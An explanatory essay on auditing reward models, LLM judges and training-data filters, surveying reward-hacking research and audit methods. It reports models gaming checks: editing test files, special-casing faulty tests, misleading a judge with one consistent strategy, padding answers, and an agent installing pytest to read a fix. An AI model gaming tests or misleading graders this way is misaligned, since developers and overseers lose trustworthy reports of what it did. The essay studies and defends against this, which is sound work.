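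HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, but it does not hold for all such measures. For example, if the only good outputs are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and those above the 99.99th, the chance of selecting a good output is 9% for n = 1, 70% for n = 20, about 10% for n = 1,000 and 99% for n = 50,000, so it changes direction twice.

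The conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is a reasonable description of a scorer that rates most outputs accurately but overrates a few at the very top. Even then, the method needs true scores and a sample with enough of the rare overrated outputs to show where quality starts to fall. It also only limits how selective developers are and doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

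### Correcting the scorer with envelope sampling

Another option is to spend the expert labels on repairing the scorer. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the experts should label. Developers usually label random outputs from the current model, which seldom include a cheat, so the corrected judge keeps its worst mistakes. Their method, envelope sampling, looks for those mistakes where training would lead:

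1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample outputs from the copy, keeping the less probable ones more often.
3. Have experts label these outputs.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
5. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far the final model falls short of one trained directly on the true reward, after a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

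$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\, C(\rho)\, \text{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the true reward, $r$ is the corrected judge's score, $\beta$ is the strength of training, and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. The variance measures the errors that remain after correction. $C(\rho)$ measures how poorly the labelled outputs could cover what the trained model writes. If training on some plausible reward would lead the model to write a certain cheat 20% of the time, and $\rho$ produces it 0.1% of the time, then $C(\rho)$ is at least 200.

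The envelope gives each output the highest probability it could have under any plausible reward, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that no other distribution has a lower worst-case $C(\rho)$.

The benefit is easiest to see in the paper's toy model. A policy writes one good output 99% of the time and each of 100 bad outputs 0.01% of the time, and the judge mistakenly prefers the bad ones. The correction fixes the judge only on outputs that an expert has labelled. With 95% probability, about 7,100 labels on the policy's own outputs would still leave at least 11% bad outputs after strong training. About 1,500 labels on envelope samples would be enough to find and correct every bad output. If bad outputs were ten times rarer to begin with, the 7,100 figure would grow to about 71,000 and the 1,500 figure would not change.

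The guarantee assumes that the true reward is within a fixed distance of the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically cannot verify. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, whereas a filter applies a hard cut-off. Still, in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not.

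Every long output has a tiny probability, and the formula that favours rarer outputs gives almost the same weight to all outputs with tiny probabilities. So for long outputs, envelope sampling amounts to labelling what a model writes after being trained against the uncorrected judge, unless the assumed error in the judge is very large.

### Cheating that passes the tests

A mechanical check can fail in the same way as a judge. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task whose true result is easy to verify. The model must combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with a file. A separate check, which is not used in training, tests the solution against the original problem and reveals which the model did.

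Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from a stronger teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. The teacher had cheated in about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so a pipeline that samples hard problems until it fills a quota would probably collect a larger share of cheating attempts.

They then fine-tuned several models on the filtered set, after which cheating was close to zero. When they next used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the tests, most of the larger models began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96.3% of cases when it always took the most probable next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues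 suggest that differences in earlier training may explain Llama-3.1-8B's resistance, but they don't test this.

Reinforcement learning without the teacher's examples produced cheating in only two of eight models. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cheating examples, because fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too. A second experiment isolated it by varying the share of cheating examples (5%, 10% or 20%) in training sets of 2,000, using three models with about 3 billion parameters. In all three, a larger share led to earlier cheating during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating with the 5% share and at roughly 50% with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with every share but took longer with the 5% share.

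The examples may also have taught a particular way to cheat. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always tampered with the tests, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without the teacher changed the problem instead. These were different models, so the teacher's data may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

In this pipeline, the filter's error did little visible harm at first. A developer who tested the model after fine-tuning would have found almost no cheating, and reading 50 of the accepted trajectories would have left a 55% chance of seeing none. The harm appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, which the filtered data had made slightly more likely. Running the original tests instead of the copy the model had edited would have stopped the test tampering, and comparing each answer with the original problem would have caught the other cheats.

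### When every accepted output is honest

Removing every cheating trajectory from the accepted set may not stop the trained model from cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, which a model could pass only by writing a special case for it. When the instructions encouraged special-casing, the model cheated 28% of the time.

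Researchers sampled ten answers to each problem using a prompt that encouraged cheating. They selected honest answers with a language-model judge and removed two or three remaining cheats by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the encouragement deleted from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. When they kept the encouragement in the training prompt, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

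The difference probably comes from the reasoning that preceded the answers. In half of the accepted examples, the model mentioned the test cases; in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that a test was wrong. The answers were honest, but the model learned to think about the tests without being told to. Hidden statistical traces, as in subliminal learning, can't be the whole explanation, because training other models on the same examples also made them cheat more than training with the original instructions did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, still cheated less overall after training.

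Azarbal and colleagues tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation most directly. They chose instructions that openly encouraged cheating, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

The five-step pipeline makes a similar swap when it drops the critique from the training example. If the critique indicates that more citations would earn a higher score, the policy's reasoning may discuss how to satisfy the grader, and training would teach it to reason that way even without the critique. Keeping only the final answer would remove the obvious traces of this reasoning. Azarbal has since worked on a method that uses such a swap constructively. The model writes its outputs under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on them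 under more permissive instructions.

### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

The most detailed comparison of judges comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta, who trained policies by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The larger model that had supplied the judges' labels, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the finished policies:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the larger model | Policies' final scores from the larger model |
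|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, trained the same way | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the larger model almost equally often, yet policies trained against them had opposite results. A judge's agreement on a fixed set of ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how it scores the unusual outputs that a policy finds after long training. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak before it, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

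The high scores in the last two rows were not real improvements. Scores from the larger model rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the policy no longer did what users asked and consistently used one strategy to mislead the grader. The small judge may have picked up the larger model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so that the same outputs fooled both.

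Changing the grader didn't expose the problem. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target the strategy, but the model still failed to detect it, although people recognised it as soon as they read the outputs.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one judge with a rubric and evaluated them with three judges from different model families. The three judges found that the answers became more complete, but that their factual accuracy and overall quality fell. Stronger training judges reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. A common weakness was that the judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied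 only some of them. Splitting such criteria into separate items should help.

Comparing the answers a judge accepts with known answers is a more direct check when known answers exist. *When the Judge Gets Played*, a 2026 case study, describes a training run in which a small model's judged accuracy on factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% at around step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. Every other model and mixture of rewards in the experiments looked normal, so one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

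Accuracy also poorly predicted a checker's value in retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used GRPO to train a medical question-answering agent. Part of its reward came from a checker that tested whether each claim followed from the retrieved evidence. They compared four checkers and found that the spread of a checker's scores during training mattered more than its accuracy on separate examples. A strong checker led to reward hacking, and a more moderate signal gave the best answers. A signal can also be too weak, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs with identical scores.

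An answer can be well supported by evidence and still be padded. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that counted supported claims and gave little weight to relevance. The reward rose as the policy added supported but irrelevant claims, and this happened again when the experiment was rerun.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed rewards with an exact one, on a task where a model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning with the exact reward, the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The policy trained with it learned to cite too many, in one case eight where three were enough. Its explanations didn't become unusually long, so a check on length would have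 missed the change. A reward for the outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

### How much of this applies to one round of filtering

All of these judge and checker experiments used reinforcement learning, and so did the stage of Countdown-Code in which cheating took over. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the updated policy, so a trick that works once becomes more common and the policy can refine it. In the Meta experiments, the judge had scored at least 700,000 outputs before the policies' scores began to climb quickly. A filter applied to eight outputs for each of 10,000 prompts scores 80,000 outputs, all from a policy that has never trained against it. The filter can accept a cheat that the policy already writes, but the policy cannot develop a new one.

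The difference is easy to put in numbers. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's outputs are cheats that always pass, and 30% of its honest outputs pass. One round of selection multiplies the odds of a cheat by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If each trained policy reproduces the share of cheats in its training set, and honest outputs keep passing at the same rate, cheating grows as follows:

| Rounds of filtering and training | Share of outputs that are cheats |
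|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 58% |

Outputs that score well without doing the task spread more slowly if training also makes the policy better at the task. When 60% of honest outputs pass, the odds of a dishonest one rise by a factor of only 1.7 per round.

The best-of-n experiments and the work on perfect labels are closer to a single round of filtering. With 4 to 16 samples per prompt, over-optimization should usually be mild, unless the scorer's serious errors are much more common than in the one-in-1,000 example. Using a judge to choose every action of an agent applies far more optimization pressure, as does repeatedly revising an output until its score passes a threshold.

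Developers can't detect the problem from the scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rewards can rise while reward hacks make up a growing share of outputs. Even a complete record of prompts, outputs, scores and gradients doesn't reveal which accepted outputs are correct, because the record would be the same whether the verifier was right or wrong. The same argument applies to a filter's log, so detecting accepted cheats requires information from outside the filter, such as an expert's label or a test that the policy couldn't edit. A team that plans to continue with reinforcement learning has particular reason to get this information before the first round of fine-tuning, because in Countdown-Code fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to lead to reward hacking.

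## Checking the filter before training on its output

Auditors can get outside evidence about a filter from human labels, mechanical checks, edited outputs, an unrelated evaluator and small training runs. The audit below starts with the labels because later checks reuse them, and ends with the training runs because they cost the most.

### 1. Label accepted and rejected outputs

Suppose a filter has accepted 20,000 of 100,000 outputs. An auditor draws 400 at random from the accepted pile and 400 from the rejected pile, mixes them, and asks people to mark each one good or bad without seeing the scores or the filter's decisions. If there is a mechanical check that the filter didn't use, such as a hidden set of tests, it can label every output instead of a sample.

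If 36 of the 400 accepted outputs are bad, the estimated error rate is 9%, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{400}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points either way. The true rate is probably between 6.2% and 11.8%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 labels.

The rejected sample provides an estimate of how many good outputs the filter discards. If 60 of the 400 outputs in that sample are good, the rejected pile contains about 12,000 good outputs, compared with 18,200 in the accepted pile. The filter therefore keeps only about 60% of the good outputs, a figure that can't be estimated from the accepted sample alone. Losing the rest may be harmless if more sampling can replace them, but not if most of them answer hard prompts.

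To estimate what share of the policy's outputs were good before filtering, the auditor has to weight each sample by the size of its pile. Pooling the 800 labels would give 53%, when the weighted figure is 30%. The error in the estimate also depends on how the labels are divided. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits that grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. Equal samples still make sense for a filter, because the auditor wants a separate error rate for each pile.

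Rare faults need a different calculation. The chance of seeing no example of a fault with frequency $p$ in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. In Countdown-Code, about 1.2% of the accepted trajectories were cheats, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one at that rate takes

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.988} \approx 250$$

outputs. A fault in 0.1% of outputs takes about 3,000. Conversely, if $n$ outputs contain no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is roughly $3/n$, so 250 clean outputs are still compatible with a rate of 1.2%. Auditors can improve their chances by also reading the highest-scoring outputs, where a scorer's worst mistakes tend to collect, and by searching all agent trajectories for edits to test files. They should leave these targeted finds out of the estimated error rate.

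A judge can label far more outputs than people can, but the auditor has to correct for its mistakes. If the judge approves a share $q$ of the outputs, including a share $s$ of the good ones and $\alpha$ of the bad ones, the true share of good outputs is

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Suppose a judge approves 80% of the outputs that a filter accepted, and human labels show that the judge approves 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated share of good outputs is about 73%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged sample and the human labels used in the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable with few human labels.

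The correction rarely reduces the amount of human labeling needed. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and test-takers on a set of multiple-choice questions. Even assuming unlimited free judgments, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. When most answers are correct, a judge that approves nearly everything looks accurate but does little to separate good answers from bad ones.

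Human labelers may miss a plausible false fact or share the filter's bias toward lists, and they can't see the statistical patterns involved in subliminal learning.

### 2. Compare acceptance rates at equal quality

A filter may accept long answers more often because it is biased towards length or because the long answers are better. To tell these apart, the auditor compares acceptance rates by length, style, topic, language variety and source model among outputs that people labelled equally good. The auditor should sample from all outputs before filtering, or weight the accepted and rejected outputs as described earlier.

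In the earlier example of a reward model that favours compliments, the filter accepted 14.2% of answers with a compliment and 5.8% of equally good answers without one. With 50 answers of each kind, the margin of error on that 8.4-point difference would be 11.6 points, so the auditor could easily miss the bias. With 200 of each, the margin would fall to 5.8 points, which is less than the difference. The auditor can use the same set of labels to check five traits, but needs to sample more from uncommon groups, such as prompts in a minority dialect.

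For agents, the auditor can check whether a score depends on length by comparing trajectories of similar length. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* repeats its test of a scoring method on trajectories with 25 to 40 steps. Three of the score's largest components still ranked better trajectories above worse ones in more than 96% of pairs. Accuracy dropped to 83.9% for another component, which measures how well an agent narrows its scope, so part of that component's earlier accuracy came from length.

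The comparison should cover every rule in the pipeline, including those that look purely technical. The same paper starts with 155,144 coding trajectories that passed their tests. Applying a limit of 32,768 tokens and removing duplicates left 38,382. The discarded trajectories were mostly long ones, especially from one source, SWE-smith. A developer who compared only the judge's decisions would miss this loss, which may matter because long trajectories may contain useful examples of recovering from mistakes.

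Answers matched on quality can still differ in other ways. Those with lists may include examples more often, and the filter may be rewarding the examples rather than the lists.

### 3. Edit one trait and score again

Editing a trajectory can separate traits that usually occur together. The auditor adds or removes one trait that shouldn't affect the score, as He and colleagues did to test explanations, and runs both the original and the edited version through the filter.

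The edited version needs to be compared with a paraphrase, because any rewording can change a score. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. When they re-examined an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after each edit was compared with a paraphrase. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

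For a filter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Edit the trait and measure what fraction of the words changed.
2. Write a neutral paraphrase of the original that changes about the same fraction.
3. Score the edited version and the paraphrase with the same reward model or judge.
4. Average the difference between the two scores over many outputs, and count how many outputs cross the acceptance threshold in each direction.

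If adding a compliment raises scores by 0.6 on average and paraphrasing raises them by 0.1, the compliment itself accounts for 0.5. If the difference between the two score changes has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs, a sample of 100 outputs gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. The number of outputs that cross the selection threshold also matters, because even a large score change doesn't affect the training set if the output stays on the same side.

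Editing models make mistakes, so a program should screen the edits first. *DynaCF* (2026) discards an edited answer if it is empty, identical to the original or shares too few words with it (less than 55% by default). Where numbers matter, it also discards edits that change them. Removing a trait seems harder than adding one. When He and colleagues simply asked a model to make the edits, a second model rated the additions 9.4 out of 10 and the removals 8.0.

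Auditors can also edit the prompt. *Reward Auditor* alters the user's request by adding quotation marks, odd spacing, a meaningless username or an irrelevant link, none of which should change which answer is better.

Auditors have to choose the traits in advance, so they can miss a preference nobody thought of. In *BiasReducer* (2026), the most useful corrections differed between reward models and between datasets, so a published list of biases is only a starting point. If a preference remains after the comparison with a paraphrase, the labels from the first check can show whether people share it.

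### 4. Score again with an unrelated evaluator

The next check uses an evaluator from another model family that played no part in writing, criticising or selecting the outputs. It scores both accepted and rejected outputs, and both first attempts and their revisions. If the filter's reward model shows an average gain of 1.2 from revision and the new evaluator's scores show none, the gain probably comes either from the policy learning what the reward model scores highly or from regression to the mean.

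Agreement between evaluators is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that match their own. The overestimate tends to be larger when the judge and the model come from the same company or family.

Checking the filter with a judge from a different model family may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialised models that make rubric decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised judge, even when their instructions warned against a suspected cause. Checking for contradictions can also miss shared errors. A judge that approves both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, but *Decomposing and Detecting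 Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models can share an error without contradicting themselves.

The human labels let the auditor measure how much the new evaluator's errors overlap with the filter's. Suppose the new evaluator normally accepts 10% of bad outputs. If its errors are independent of the filter's, it should accept about four of the 36 bad outputs that people found in the accepted sample. If it accepts 30, it repeats most of the filter's mistakes, and its approval of the remaining outputs adds little evidence that they are good. The auditor should then have people review the outputs on which the evaluators disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.

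### 5. Train small models on three sets

An accurate filter can still select data that doesn't help the policy. The direct test is to fine-tune copies of a small model on three sets of equal size:

- the filtered set, including revisions
- a random set from the same pool
- a filtered set of first attempts, without revisions

Lambert recommends the random set as a control for any selection rule. The set without revisions shows whether the critiques are worth the compute they use, as long as developers use the compute they save to generate more first attempts.

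Two sets with the same number of trajectories can still give a model different amounts of training. In *PRIOR* (2026), a study of agents that use image tools, the random set matches the selected one on the number of trajectories, the number of tokens the model learns to produce, and the mix of tasks. Each set has 120 trajectories that use code, 120 that zoom into an image and 80 that answer directly. The models trained on the two sets then get the same reinforcement learning before they are compared. Teams that plan to use reinforcement learning should also apply it to both models before comparing them, because the cheating in Countdown-Code was almost invisible before that stage.

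Published comparisons with random selection show mixed results. *Dockerless* (2026) selects coding trajectories with a verifier that doesn't run the code. *ClawTrack* selects successful agent trajectories by how well the agent worked. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trains a model to reason in Greek and selects examples that show the model trying ideas and correcting itself.

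| Training set and test | Random selection | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 coding trajectories, SWE-bench Verified | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| The same, SWE-bench Multilingual | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| The same, SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| 5,000 agent trajectories, 14-billion-parameter model, best of three attempts | 34 | 44 |
| The same, 30-billion-parameter model | 57 | 73 |
| The same, 80-billion-parameter model | 67 | 86 |
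| 15,607 Greek reasoning examples, average accuracy | 69.0 | 69.5 |

In the coding experiment, training on the whole pool of 16,000 trajectories did not improve on the untrained model in any of the three tests, so the data was useful only after selection. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), by contrast, random selection did at least as well as picking the best trajectory on all three datasets when the model had three attempts.

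The Greek result is not strong evidence that selection is useless. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. With that much noise, one run per set could hide a benefit of several points. They give a formula for the number of runs each set needs, for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

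$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the reported value of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40 runs per set. If $\sigma$ were 1 point, six runs per set would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, but that is better than assuming it is zero.

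The test measures should be ones the filter didn't use, such as hidden tests or blind human comparisons. They should also cover behaviour, because accuracy can miss large changes. For example, one model never reasoned in Greek on 1,000 Greek questions before fine-tuning, but its fine-tuned versions did so about 98% of the time, with little change in accuracy. This behaviour was stable across random seeds. For a filter, useful measures include answer length, the share of answers with each suspect trait, variety among correct answers, and how often the model tampers with tests.

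Larger models don't always behave like small ones, as the differences between models in Countdown-Code suggest. A good result with a small model is a reason to move on to the full-size policy and repeat the same measurements there.

### Auditing throughout training: MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on a family of large open models, describes audits before and during reinforcement learning. Automated tests set the reward for each coding task, and Xiaomi checks these tests. An agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent sees the attempts, the task, the tests, a correct patch and the complete logs. The second agent first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the test result. If it judges a passing attempt wrong, the tests may be missing something. If it judges a failing attempt correct, they may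 be too strict. Xiaomi also reruns the tests eight times to find any that give inconsistent results.

A separate "hack agent" then looked for ways to get the reward without doing the work. In one earlier cheat, an agent asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix. Xiaomi closed each route by removing leftover files or blocking network access, then ran the hack agent again, repeating this until the hack agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

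The policy may still find new cheats as it learns, so audits continue throughout training. For most coding tasks, a grading agent examines each group of attempts that includes both successes and failures. When it has evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the group's average is calculated. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass and one of the four cheated. The correction changes the cheating attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) from 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to 0 − 0.19 = −0.19. Training then makes the cheat less likely instead of more likely, whereas a filter could only discard the attempt.

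Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. With about 25,000 trajectories per training step, that could still mean nearly 500 cheats per step, and the true share could be higher because the figure excludes cheats that the grader missed. If the grader caught 60% of cheats, a confirmed share of 2% would mean a true share of 3.3%. Having people label a random sample of the supposedly honest trajectories would give a better estimate.

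### Regrading a judge every week: Netflix

Netflix audits a judge that checks text for viewers instead of training data, but the judge works in a loop very similar to the five-step pipeline. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a short explanation of why a viewer might like a title. A judge passes the explanation or gives a reason for rejecting it, and the model can revise it up to three times. If it still fails, Netflix shows no explanation.

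In tests, the system processed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people regraded about 300 of them. The sample included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people graded each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct. Netflix then measured how often the judge caught bad explanations, how often it passed good ones, and how often it rejected a bad one for the same reason as the human graders. The last measure matters because the judge's reason becomes the instruction for the revision.

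Netflix sets the judge's pass mark on each measure at two standard deviations below the average human grader's score. This allows for difficult weeks, but it can be lenient. If three graders score 96%, 90% and 84%, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so a judge could pass with 78%. The sample is also too small to rule out rare faults. If 100 of the 300 explanations had passed immediately and all were good, up to 3% of all explanations that pass immediately could still be bad.

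The judge stayed within its limits in every week of a five-week trial, so the trial never tested the planned response, which is to rewrite the rubric and have a person approve it. When graders read the explanations, they still found some that were confusing despite meeting every required criterion, as well as comparisons of stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's blog post of 14 October, adds that some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". When such a pattern recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines that both the graders and the judge use.

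In the trial, viewers who saw explanations had 0.3% more browsing sessions that ended in successful viewing than viewers who saw none. No group saw unfiltered explanations, so the result doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| People reject many accepted outputs | The threshold is too low, or the evaluator is weak on this task | Raise the threshold, add a mechanical check or change the evaluator |
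| People approve many rejected outputs on one topic or in one dialect | Scores aren't comparable across prompts, or the evaluator lacks suitable training data | Set thresholds within groups, or add human comparisons from that group |
| Good outputs with a trait pass more often, and adding the trait raises scores more than a paraphrase does | Judge bias | Correct the part of the preference that people don't share |
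| Good outputs with a trait pass more often, but adding it changes nothing | A related trait, or another rule such as a length limit | Test related traits and measure losses at each step |
| Revisions gain points only from the original scorer | Regression to the mean, or critiques that target the scorer | Re-score both versions with another evaluator and retest the critic |
| Both evaluators approve outputs that people reject | Shared errors | Use human labels or a mechanical check for these outputs |
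| Successful agents edited tests or found a published solution | Weak tests or a leaky environment | Restore the original tests, close the leak and check old trajectories again |
| The filtered set trains no better than a random one | Uninformative scores, or too few runs | Estimate the noise, then change the evaluator or drop the filter |
| Revisions train no better than extra first attempts | Critiques add little | Spend the compute on more samples |
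| The trained model's answers become too similar | Selection is too narrow | Keep several accepted answers per prompt |

### When to reject a filter

Developers should set their limits before they see the results. They should not train on a filter's output if any of these conditions holds:

- The upper end of the margin for bad accepted outputs exceeds the limit. If the limit is 10%, a result of 9% plus or minus 2.8 points isn't good enough.
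- The accepted set contains a confirmed cheat whose cause is still unfixed, especially if reinforcement learning will follow.
- The filter rejects good outputs from an important group much more often than equally good outputs from others.
- The improvement from selection or revision disappears when people compare the outputs blind.
- With enough runs to detect a useful difference, the filtered set does no better than the random one. Those outputs may be harmless, but the filter isn't worth its cost.

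After the developers repair the filter, the auditor needs a fresh sample. The auditor can use the old one to confirm that the mistakes in it were fixed, but a threshold or rubric adjusted to those 400 outputs will perform better on them than on the rest.
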